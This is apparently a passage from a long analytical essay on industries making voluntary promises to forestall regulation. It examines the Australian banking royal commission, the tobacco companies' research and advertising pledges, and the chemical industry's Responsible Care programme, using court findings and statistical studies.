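In the letter, published as ANZ's *Joint CEOs and Chairs letter* (2017), the bankers repeated their view that an inquiry was unwarranted, but asked for one to end the political uncertainty. They wanted a retired judge to lead it, under terms of reference free of political influence, and they wanted it to cover insurance, superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system) and other lenders as well as banks. They also asked that it take account of the reforms already made, replace other current inquiries as far as practicable, and report in good time.

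The Australian Banking Association said more bluntly in *Royal Commission* (2017) that banking was too important to leave to "minor parties and fringe elements", and warned that politicians might trade favours over the terms of reference. So the banks still didn't want an inquiry, but they could no longer stop one, and they preferred one designed by a government they could talk to.

The banks got most of what they asked for in their letter. On 14 December 2017 the Governor-General appointed Hayne, a former High Court judge, to examine banking, superannuation and financial services, with a final report due by 1 February 2019. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced this, because the government might well have chosen a judge and a broad scope anyway.

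The short timetable probably helped the banks most. The public sent in more than 10,000 complaints, and Hayne could examine only a small selection in public hearings. According to Long, critics said the commission had too little time. But Hayne decided against asking for an extension, though many people urged him to. He thought that more examples wouldn't change his conclusions, and that prolonged doubt about the banks could damage the economy.

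The broad scope may have backfired on the banks. It spread the commission's attention across insurers and pension funds, but it also took in the advice and superannuation businesses the banks owned, where some of the worst conduct came to light. The banks also could not negotiate over the commission's power to demand documents and testimony. Euromoney's *Australia Royal Commission* noted that NAB lost its chairman and chief executive at the same time after the final report. Henry, the chairman, had sent the letter, and Thorburn, the chief executive, had signed it.

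### Fees for no service

Financial advisers used to earn their income largely from commissions paid by the companies whose products they sold. A law passed in 2012 banned many of these commissions, so advisers began charging clients an annual fee. Firms took the fee automatically from the client's investment or superannuation account, where few people noticed it.

In return for the fee, the client might be entitled to little more than a yearly review. At one CBA-owned firm, just offering the review was enough to justify the fee. The firm also kept fees from clients who had no adviser because theirs had left, and some of the clients charged were dead.

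Thorburn told the commission that this was "just professional negligence", and the head of the prudential regulator, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, blamed much of it on poor computer systems. The Financial Services Royal Commission rejected both explanations because too many large firms had taken too much money over too many years, and their systems had recorded the income. Hayne told ASIC that at least two firms might have committed the crime of dishonest conduct. ASIC had apparently not considered whether charging these fees was a crime until a lawyer asked a witness about it at a hearing in August 2018.

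Estimates of the compensation due rose quickly:

| Date | Compensation for fees for no service |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | $178 million (estimate) |
| August 2018 | $850 million (estimate) |
| December 2022 | $4.4 billion (paid or offered) |

The last figure, from ASIC's final update, covers six institutions and is about 25 times the 2016 estimate. NAB accounted for $1.38 billion and CBA for $1.12 billion. Westpac had told ASIC in 2016 that it had found a systemic problem with only one adviser, but it eventually paid or offered $970 million. The institutions also paid $270 million for bad advice, which brought the total to $4.7 billion.

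The commission was only partly responsible for this. ASIC had uncovered the practice and was already pressing for repayment, and the total would probably have grown without the hearings. But the firms had been slow, and some had argued over legal technicalities. The hearings also prompted firms to look for problems they had never checked for. In April 2018, the commission heard that a CBA subsidiary had charged fees to dead clients. NAB then searched its records and reported the same problem in May. AMP, a large wealth manager, reported in June that it had kept insurance premiums taken from 3,124 dead customers, and by September the number had risen to 4,645.

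Economic models of preemption, such as the polluting factory example in the previous section, tend to assume that the firm knows how much harm it does. Many of the advice firms didn't know, because they hadn't kept records of whether clients received any service. Narev may have been sincere in saying that no board discussion had made him fear scrutiny, since an executive can be unaware of a problem that nobody in the company has looked for. An inquiry can force the company to look for such problems.

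### What the six measures covered

The Australian Banking Association's *Submission to Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry* (2018), written after the association had changed its name slightly, describes the banks' progress. The table compares that progress with the findings in the commission's final report.

| Promise of April 2016 | Progress by March 2018 | What the commission found or recommended |
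|---|---|---|
| Review sales commissions | Banks had accepted Sedgwick's recommendations, for completion by 2020 | Rewards for sales and profit drove misconduct; carry out Sedgwick's proposals in full, as a first step |
| Improve complaints and compensation | Every member bank had a customer advocate | Some firms gave repayment low priority; set up a last-resort compensation scheme |
| Protect whistleblowers | Banks had adopted common principles | No specific recommendation |
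| Keep bad staff out of the industry | Reference checks had replaced the register | Firms shared too little information about advisers; create a single disciplinary body |
| Strengthen the code of practice | ASIC was considering a new code | Make the code's main promises to customers enforceable by law |
| Support ASIC | The industry levy was in place | ASIC relied too much on negotiated outcomes; change its approach to enforcement |

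The banks had picked sensible topics, and the commission took up most of them. But none of the six measures mentioned fees for no service, although ASIC's investigation into them had been public for a year. The closest was an offer to help ASIC widen its review of how firms compensated customers. Sedgwick's review didn't cover these fees either, since it dealt with people who sold banking products such as mortgages and credit cards.

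Pay reform was the most substantial concession, and an experiment at ANZ shows why banks might have hesitated over it. For 15 months, the bank removed individual sales targets from staff in one district and judged them partly on customer measures instead. Customers were more satisfied, but sales fell and the district did worse than the overall branch network. ANZ concluded that sales targets still had a role. It later tried shared targets in 50 branches, and its chief executive told the commission that customers seemed better off and business hadn't suffered.

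Sedgwick found no systemic issues that would justify banning product-based payments outright, but Hayne, who could examine a wider range of businesses and compel evidence, found that the pursuit of profit and personal gain drove the misconduct in almost every case.

### The banks' own case

In its submission, the Australian Banking Association counted at least 57 federal inquiries and reviews since 2008, which had produced about 420 recommendations affecting banks and about 44 government reforms. The association also described the industry's programme as the largest the sector had ever undertaken on its own initiative. This implied that the authorities had already found the main problems and that solutions were under way.

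ASIC had found that banks were charging fees for no service before the commission was set up. Hayne acknowledged that existing law already reflected, in a piecemeal way, the basic standards he wanted, such as acting fairly and not misleading customers.

However, the number of inquiries shows little about what they examined. The association's count left out those mainly about insurance and superannuation, so it couldn't show that anyone had dealt with the problems in those industries. The bankers had also been careless with a similar count in their 2017 letter. In the draft, they claimed to have taken part in 51 inquiries and reviews since 2014, but in the final version they claimed the same number since the global financial crisis, a period more than twice as long.

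The bigger problem is that the earlier reforms hadn't stopped the misconduct, and one of them, the 2012 ban on many commissions, had inadvertently encouraged a new kind by pushing advisers towards ongoing fees. Industry groups had helped negotiate that law in monthly meetings, and its transitional rules let some firms wait until 2015 to ask clients to renew their fee agreements.

The regulator, ASIC, had also made little use of its existing powers. It took no enforcement action over fees for no service until shortly before the April 2018 hearings on them, and had concentrated on getting customers repaid. It secured formal undertakings from ANZ and CBA only days before the hearings began. Narev had argued that strong regulators could achieve anything a royal commission could, but ASIC had had three years to do so. Hayne said, "Saying sorry and promising not to do it again has not prevented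 recurrence."

Ian McPhee, the former auditor-general who oversaw the banks' own reform programme, reported in January 2018 that the industry had completed six of 13 planned measures. His report helped show whether banks were keeping their promises, but it couldn't show whether they were still charging customers for services they didn't provide.

### What lasted

Several of the voluntary measures survived because public authorities took them over, but the staff register never appeared. Parliament wrote the ASIC levy into law in 2017. The new code took effect in 2019 after ASIC approved it, and reference checks for financial advisers became a legal requirement in 2021. The commission backed Sedgwick's pay reforms, although Hayne warned banks to follow them in spirit as well as to the letter.

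Hayne made 76 recommendations and referred 24 cases to regulators, and the government promised to act on every recommendation, according to SBS's *Australian banking sector 'dishonest', scathing final royal commission report finds*. One of the most important was that borrowers, rather than lenders, should pay mortgage brokers. But the government's initial response left that change to a later review, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's summary, *Financial Services Royal Commission Final Report* (2019). In March 2019, after brokers campaigned against the reforms, the government abandoned a plan to ban trail commissions, which lenders pay brokers each year for as long as a loan lasts.

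In 2020, the government went further and tried to repeal most of the rules on responsible lending, which Hayne had recommended keeping. The bill never passed. A royal commission can only recommend laws, and lobbyists can still press the government after it reports. Repayments to customers were harder to stop by lobbying. Banks and other firms kept making them for nearly four years after Hayne finished, and paid or offered another $1.1 billion in the second half of 2022 alone.

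## What did the tobacco companies promise, and what do their own files say about why?

The Australian royal commission uncovered a great deal about how banks treated their customers, but much less about what the bankers privately thought of the reforms they had offered. We can find out what cigarette executives thought of their own companies' promises because American lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to hand over memos, laboratory reports and lawyers' letters. A public archive now holds 14 million industry documents, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation*. Researchers can compare what a company promised with what its executives wrote to each other about the promise.

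In 1999 the US government sued nine manufacturers and two of their trade organisations under a law written to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the defendants had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling but dismissed the trade organisations from the case.

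The *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, which the Department of Justice filed in 2007 to defend the ruling, quotes many of Kessler's findings and the documents behind them. A party naturally picks the most damaging passages for its brief, but Kessler had heard the companies' side too, and she didn't accept everything the government alleged. For example, the government didn't convince her that the companies had deliberately held back safer cigarettes.

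### The research promise of 1954

On 15 December 1953, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country.

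In the advertisement, the companies said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research because the old name made it sound as if the industry was in charge.

The threat in 1953 came from scientists and frightened customers rather than government investigators, so the Frank Statement wasn't originally a way to head off an inquiry. But it gave the companies an answer to every later threat, because as long as they were paying for research, they could ask people to wait for the results. In 1972 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, described what the companies had been doing for nearly twenty years as a "holding strategy". They created doubt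 about the health charge without denying it, and insisted that only more research could settle the question.

The committee paid for real science, and it had a board of scientific advisers whose credentials the companies advertised. But the board's projects almost never dealt directly with smoking and lung cancer. Most of the money went to research on other possible causes of cancer, such as genes and pollution. The companies' lawyers also ran separate "special projects", which bypassed the advisers and were meant to produce results that favoured the industry. The companies spent more than $18 million on these between 1966 and 1990. The Tobacco Institute then cited the scientists' conclusions without revealing who had paid for them.

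Kessler found that the committee was "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" that used the premise of independent research to deny the harms of smoking and reassure the public. In her view, the committee always put publicity ahead of science.

Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists were answering the question the committee was supposed to investigate. In 1956, researchers at R.J. Reynolds reported that cigarette smoke contained highly carcinogenic chemicals. Two years later, the research director of Philip Morris wrote that evidence was building that heavy smoking contributed to lung cancer. By 1962, scientists at Reynolds considered the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant. In 1990, the industry was still publicly calling the matter unproven.

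At the trial, the companies argued that their pledges were not false when they made them and that they had kept them over the following decades. The first claim isn't absurd. The companies had identified known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by 1954, but that alone doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, and even the Department of Justice conceded that they may have hoped further research would support them. The case against them is much stronger from the late 1950s, when their own scientists were telling them that smoking did cause cancer. The research promise may therefore have begun as wishful thinking and become a deception as the companies learned more.

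### The advertising code of 1964

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within weeks, the FTC proposed a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements.

The manufacturers announced their own advertising code in April, while the FTC was still considering its rule. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21 and not to make health claims without good evidence. They appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce the code. He could fine a company up to $100,000, a kind of penalty that few voluntary codes have.

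The FTC still issued its rule in June, but in 1965 Congress passed a law that put a mild warning on packs and barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. It is hard to tell how much the code contributed, because the tobacco-growing states had powerful representatives in Congress who would have fought the FTC anyway.

The timing is the plainest sign of the code's purpose, but the ban on health claims is also suspicious. It probably stopped some misleading advertisements, but it also matched a private agreement the companies made in 1953, when Hill & Knowlton got them to accept that none of them would suggest its brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what". A company that advertised a safer cigarette would be admitting that other cigarettes were dangerous.

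The companies did not keep their promise about young people. Kessler found that they marketed cigarettes to people under 21 and falsely denied it. In a 1981 report on young smokers, Philip Morris researchers called today's teenager "tomorrow's potential regular customer" (reproduced in OxySuisse's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking*).

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a strategic plan written in 1989 for a major tobacco company based in Britain. The plan suggests that at least one company knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing were ineffective, and promoted them to keep out mandatory rules and gain access to governments. The plan was written 25 years after the American code, so it is only indirect evidence of what the companies intended in 1964.

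### Programmes to stop children smoking

By the 1980s, legislators were considering tighter limits on how the companies sold and advertised cigarettes. The companies responded with programmes that were supposed to discourage young people from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, one programme, for parents, appeared in states considering restrictions on marketing to the young, and won endorsements from doctors and legislators.

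Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 internal documents to find out what the programmes were for. UCSF, where Ling and Glantz worked, summarised their results in *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002). They found no evidence that the programmes ever discussed addiction to nicotine or the other dangers of smoking. The programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults. The hope in one Tobacco Institute document was that this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

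In 1991, Philip Morris wrote that it would judge the success of its youth programmes by whether there were fewer bills restricting its sales and marketing, and whether laws favouring the industry passed. The Tobacco Institute had already asked its lobbyists in the mid-1980s to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. But the three researchers found no sign that the industry had ever studied whether the programmes reduced smoking.

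Memos like these are good evidence of motive, but people who want a budget tend to stress whatever their bosses care about. A manager who sincerely wanted fewer teenagers to smoke might still have described a programme as useful for lobbying. Researchers and lawyers also choose which documents to quote from an enormous archive. What the companies measured is harder to explain away, because if they had wanted both fewer bills and fewer young smokers, they would presumably have counted both.

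*Effect of televised, tobacco company-Funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how many of the industry's prevention advertisements young people had seen. The study combined these estimates with a national school survey that 103,172 students answered between 1999 and 2002, and allowed for other influences such as cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertisements.

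The industry's advertisements for young people had little relation to what students believed about smoking or whether they smoked. Its advertisements urging parents to talk to their children may have made matters worse. Among students in the tenth and twelfth grades, mostly aged 15 to 18, each additional viewing was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95% confidence interval 4% to 19%). If 20% of students would otherwise have smoked, 12% higher odds would mean that about 22% did.

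This doesn't prove that the advertisements caused anyone to smoke. The companies may, for example, have bought more airtime in places where teenage smoking was already rising. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed the same young people over time. Those who remembered the industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to intend to smoke soon, but not significantly more likely to start. Those who remembered the rival "truth" campaign were less likely to start. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation behind "truth", so the comparison should be treated with some caution. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that the industry's advertisements did no good, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

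The companies may not have wanted the programmes to do much more. Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted in court that the aim was to delay smoking until 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. A public health campaign tries to persuade people never to start, whereas someone who only delays smoking until 18 can still be a customer for fifty years.

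### Keeping the concessions small

In economic models of preemption, each company would rather let its competitors make the concessions. The cigarette companies also worried that one of them would concede too much.

In 1976 the chairman of Imperial Tobacco proposed that the heads of several large companies meet discreetly to plan a common defence, under the name Operation Berkshire. They first aimed to agree that members would voluntarily make "no concessions beyond a certain point". They feared that governments could otherwise target companies or countries one by one. The group that came out of these meetings later took the name INFOTAB.

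A quarrel in 1983 shows what the companies stood to lose if they competed over health. Philip Morris's Dutch subsidiary ran advertisements warning that smokers of Barclay, its competitor BAT's "low tar" brand, would take in six times as much tar and nicotine as the pack stated if they slightly squeezed the filter between their lips. BAT's chairman complained to the head of Philip Morris in New York and suspended BAT's cooperation with INFOTAB. Philip Morris then promised to tell its managers not to use anti-smoking statements for competitive gain.

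When Philip Morris raised the matter again in 1987, BAT planned an ultimatum. Unless the attacks on Barclay stopped, it would tell consumers that the machine tests behind the printed figures were unreliable for every company's ventilated cigarettes. Either company could have simply told smokers this important fact about what they were inhaling. The two companies dropped the public dispute at a meeting near Gatwick airport in 1989.

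### The marketing standards of 2001

In the late 1990s the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a treaty to control tobacco. All the major international tobacco companies were alarmed, according to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, which draws on their internal documents. They worried about both the treaty and the national laws it might encourage.

Between 1999 and 2001, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked on a voluntary system of global regulation as an alternative to the treaty (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, *Project Cerberus*, 2008). They planned a code of conduct, with an independent body to audit the companies, and wanted to focus attention on preventing youth smoking. In September 2001, while governments were still negotiating, the companies announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, without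 the independent audit body.

This concession did not stop the treaty. The WHO's member states adopted it unanimously in May 2003, and 168 parties signed it, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The companies kept promoting the standards as an alternative.

This offer may have failed partly because the companies made it after their files had become public. By then governments had seen why the companies made their earlier promises, and the treaty itself requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. In 1964, by contrast, Congress had to judge the advertising code without seeing the private agreement of 1953. Leaving out the auditor can't have helped, although the companies' critics would probably have rejected the standards even with one.

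### What half a century of delay allowed

Kessler's ruling came more than 52 years after the Frank Statement. Researchers published the first study of internal industry documents in 1995, but even that was 41 years after the statement. The gap was shorter for the later promises, presumably because the archive was already open. Landman and her colleagues published their study 11 years after Philip Morris wrote its criteria for success, and Mamudu and colleagues described Project Cerberus seven years after the companies announced the marketing standards.

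Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they appealed. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, the corrections reached cigarette packs in November 2018, and shops had to start displaying them in July 2023, more than 69 years after the Frank Statement.

Kessler also found that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Most of those deaths can't be blamed on the research promise, because packs had carried a warning since 1966 and many people smoked even though they believed it. But if the promise and the publicity around it accounted for even one in a hundred of the deaths, that would be about 4,000 people a year.

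The delay also gave the companies time to get rid of evidence. Kessler found that they had destroyed and suppressed documents, and some companies were still losing documents during the case. In 2004 she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its senior executives had violated her order to preserve records, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The surviving files may therefore make the companies look better than they should.

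The companies also kept much of the money they made. In 2005 the appeals court ruled that the government couldn't use the racketeering law to recover profits from past deception. A 1998 settlement did require the manufacturers to make large payments to the states, but by the time they signed it, they had been selling cigarettes under the research promise for 44 years.

### The trouble with an industry that got caught

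We can read the tobacco companies' files only because the companies behaved badly enough for people to sue them, so we can't conclude from this case that other industries' promises would look just as bad if we could read their files.

For example, suppose 100 industries make voluntary promises and ten of them are lying. Lawsuits open the files of eight of the liars and two honest industries. A historian who reads all ten archives will find deception in 80% of them, although only 10% of the industries were lying. To estimate the true rate, she would need the files of industries chosen at random, whether or not anyone had sued them.

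*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* cites strong evidence that other industries use similar tactics, and argues against treating tobacco as unique. That makes it less likely that cigarette companies were an exception. But it doesn't show that they were typical, since researchers tend to look for these tactics in industries they already distrust, such as those that sell unhealthy food.

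Liggett, the smallest manufacturer in the case, broke with the others. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, restricted its advertising, and helped the federal government and the states with their cases against its competitors. Kessler found that Liggett had left the conspiracy, and she imposed no orders on it. Liggett may have done all this to save itself, but its concessions gave investigators evidence instead of a reason to wait, which is what the research committee had given them.

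The companies' deception was also extreme because of their product. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so no honest reform could have removed the danger and left the business intact. Most firms that face an inquiry have more room to improve. A chemical company, for instance, can repair a leaking valve and go on selling chemicals.

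## Did the chemical industry's voluntary programme make its plants cleaner?

Chemical companies promised repairs of that kind across their whole industry through a programme called Responsible Care. Its effect is unusually easy to test because many American plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government every year since 1987. Researchers can use those reports to compare companies that made the promise with companies that didn't, without needing private memos.

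### What the companies promised

In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The rest of the industry suffered for it too. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey that Dow's Canadian company had run shortly before the leak. People who lived within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged Dow by their image of the whole industry. So Dow couldn't rescue its reputation just by running its own plants well.

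The Canadian trade association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members were reluctant to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might treat it as the standard of proper care. In 1984, after Bhopal and an unfavourable opinion poll, the association made the statement a condition of membership, and it later developed detailed codes. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

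The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It prescribed procedures but let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

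Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company by the time King and Lenox wrote.

The programme required member plants to make their policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 of them with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

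### The laws that came anyway

The companies hoped to regain public trust and forestall regulation. The president of the Canadian association warned that public distrust could bring "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions".

The United States imposed many of those restrictions anyway. According to a Greenpeace briefing on toxic air pollution, a 1986 law had already created the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of what each plant releases. In 1990, a year after the companies ratified Responsible Care, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to tighten controls on hazardous air pollutants, require new rules to prevent accidents, and create an independent investigator, the US Chemical Safety Board. In 1992 the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, added a standard for managing dangerous chemical processes.

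Congress modelled the board on the NTSB, the transport accident investigator. The board cannot write rules, but it may enter a site after an accident and "do all things necessary for a proper investigation", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997). Existing regulators had trouble getting into sites. In January 1997, for example, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials were kept out of a California refinery after a fatal explosion.

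President Clinton appointed the board's members in 1994, but they had no money to operate until late 1997. The board began work on 5 January 1998, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (2023). The country therefore went more than seven years without the chemical accident investigator that the law had created. Attributing the delay to Responsible Care would be a stretch, since Congress can leave an agency unfunded for many reasons.

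The board looks for causes as well as violations. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, its investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators, and deferred maintenance. *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (Maui News, June 2026) reported that the White House wanted to eliminate the board, which has fewer than 50 employees. Congress has rejected such proposals before.

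In Canada the programme seems to have protected the industry better. Moffet and colleagues write that the Canadian association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. They also write that its officials credited the programme with the government's willingness to accept voluntary commitments on some issues, such as benzene emissions. The association's members had more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which may have helped, since people seem more willing to accept a voluntary programme instead of a law when nearly the whole industry takes part.

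### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the release register to follow 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals according to the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

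On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year in the comparison of companies and 0.021 in the comparison of plants. The differences are small and might reflect something else about the kind of company that joins. To allow for that, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it did no good.

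Another of their results is harder to dismiss. Before 1990, the association's members were cutting their total toxic releases about as fast as non-members. From 1990 on, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. This gap remained significant when each company was compared with itself over time.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. A trade association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement under Responsible Care, although the improvement sped up mostly at companies that hadn't joined.

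### Why dirtier companies joined

King and Lenox also found that the companies that joined tended to run plants that polluted more than similar ones outside the programme, and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A voluntary programme also offers a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can tell a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice. A dirty company is more likely to need that defence, and it may also have more to learn from the other members.

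Suppose membership costs 2 in fees and paperwork. A clean company, which rarely faces lawsuits or protests, gains 1 from being a member and stays out. A dirty company gains 5 and joins. Now suppose members must also complete an audited clean-up, which would cost the dirty company 4. Joining would cost it 6 in total for a gain of 5, so it would stay out. Membership would then be worth more to clean companies, because the public could treat it as evidence that a company was clean.

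Large companies with famous names were also more likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The programme didn't collapse, as an insurance market can under adverse selection. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their releases more carefully.

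### A better comparison

If dirtier companies join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead in either direction. Members might improve slowly because their plants are hard to clean up, or quickly because they have many cheap improvements left to make. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

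The two economists used Dow as an example. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care, since it would have to cut pollution there anyway. Joining would commit all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana where nobody had complained. If the Louisiana plant's releases then differed from those of similar plants, the programme would be a plausible cause. For companies with only one plant, the economists used other predictors of joining, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

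The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%.

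The method relies on events in New Jersey affecting Louisiana only through the programme. If Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from one plant to the other, the programme would look better than it was, so this can't explain the unfavourable result. But if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana to escape the pressure, the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution in Louisiana to the programme.

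In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, the two economists found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few. The 15.9% figure is therefore rather uncertain. The finding that members did not become cleaner than comparable non-members is much better supported, because two teams reached it by different methods.

### The case for the programme

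The best evidence in the programme's favour is *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same two economists (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

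The estimated 69% reduction is probably too high. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The 69% figure is correct only if member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. Member plants may well have been more dangerous, but that is a large difference. The data also included only 304 accidents, and the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Matching members with similar non-members gives an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, a fall of roughly 30%.

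Even the lower figure would be an achievement, and there is a good explanation for why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Safer plants save their owners money on insurance and lawsuits, and workers have every reason to cooperate. Preventing accidents often mainly requires managers to be more careful, and a chief executive who has to sign an annual report may take more care. Cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might see no financial return. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest.

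Defenders can also argue that the programme raised standards for everyone. Canadian companies charged with an environmental offence can escape liability by showing that they took proper care, and courts judge this partly by what is normal in the industry. Moffet and colleagues think that even chemical companies that didn't sign up will increasingly have to meet something like the Responsible Care standard, an outcome the reluctant members' lawyers had feared.

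The programme could also have produced King and Lenox's results by raising standards for everyone. Members had to audit their suppliers and customers, and campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If those companies cleaned up for these reasons, the programme would have worked even though its members appeared to do worse than non-members. The data can't rule this out, because there was no American chemical industry without Responsible Care to compare with. But the laws of 1986 and 1990 applied to non-members too, and are a simpler explanation.

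### Outside auditors

The research seems to have embarrassed the industry into changing the programme. When Lenox presented further results in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later said that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in reforming the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

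In June 2002 the association approved a requirement for outside certification, which took effect in 2005. Members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King and Lenox had argued that a programme like this needed informed outsiders and real penalties, so the change made it possible to test their advice about outsiders.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either. An earlier draft of that paper also found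 that the programme no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

The auditors may have made little difference because they checked a company's management system, and the programme had never set a limit on how much a plant could pollute. A plant could have excellent procedures for reviewing its waste, pass its audit, and go on releasing the same amount. Accidents are also so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

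The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still reports progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition gave a 2% rise since 2017, along with a 14% rise in the number of plants reporting these pollutants. Neither edition compares members with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of either change was due to the programme.

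Outsiders could make that comparison for the 1990s only because Congress had required both members and non-members to report their releases. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries.

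## What have social media companies announced just before hearings?

Outsiders can't easily make that comparison for social media, because no American law requires the companies to publish regular figures on how often their products harm children. But the companies' announcements and their dates are public, and several of their best-known safety measures came out within a week of a hearing or vote in Congress.

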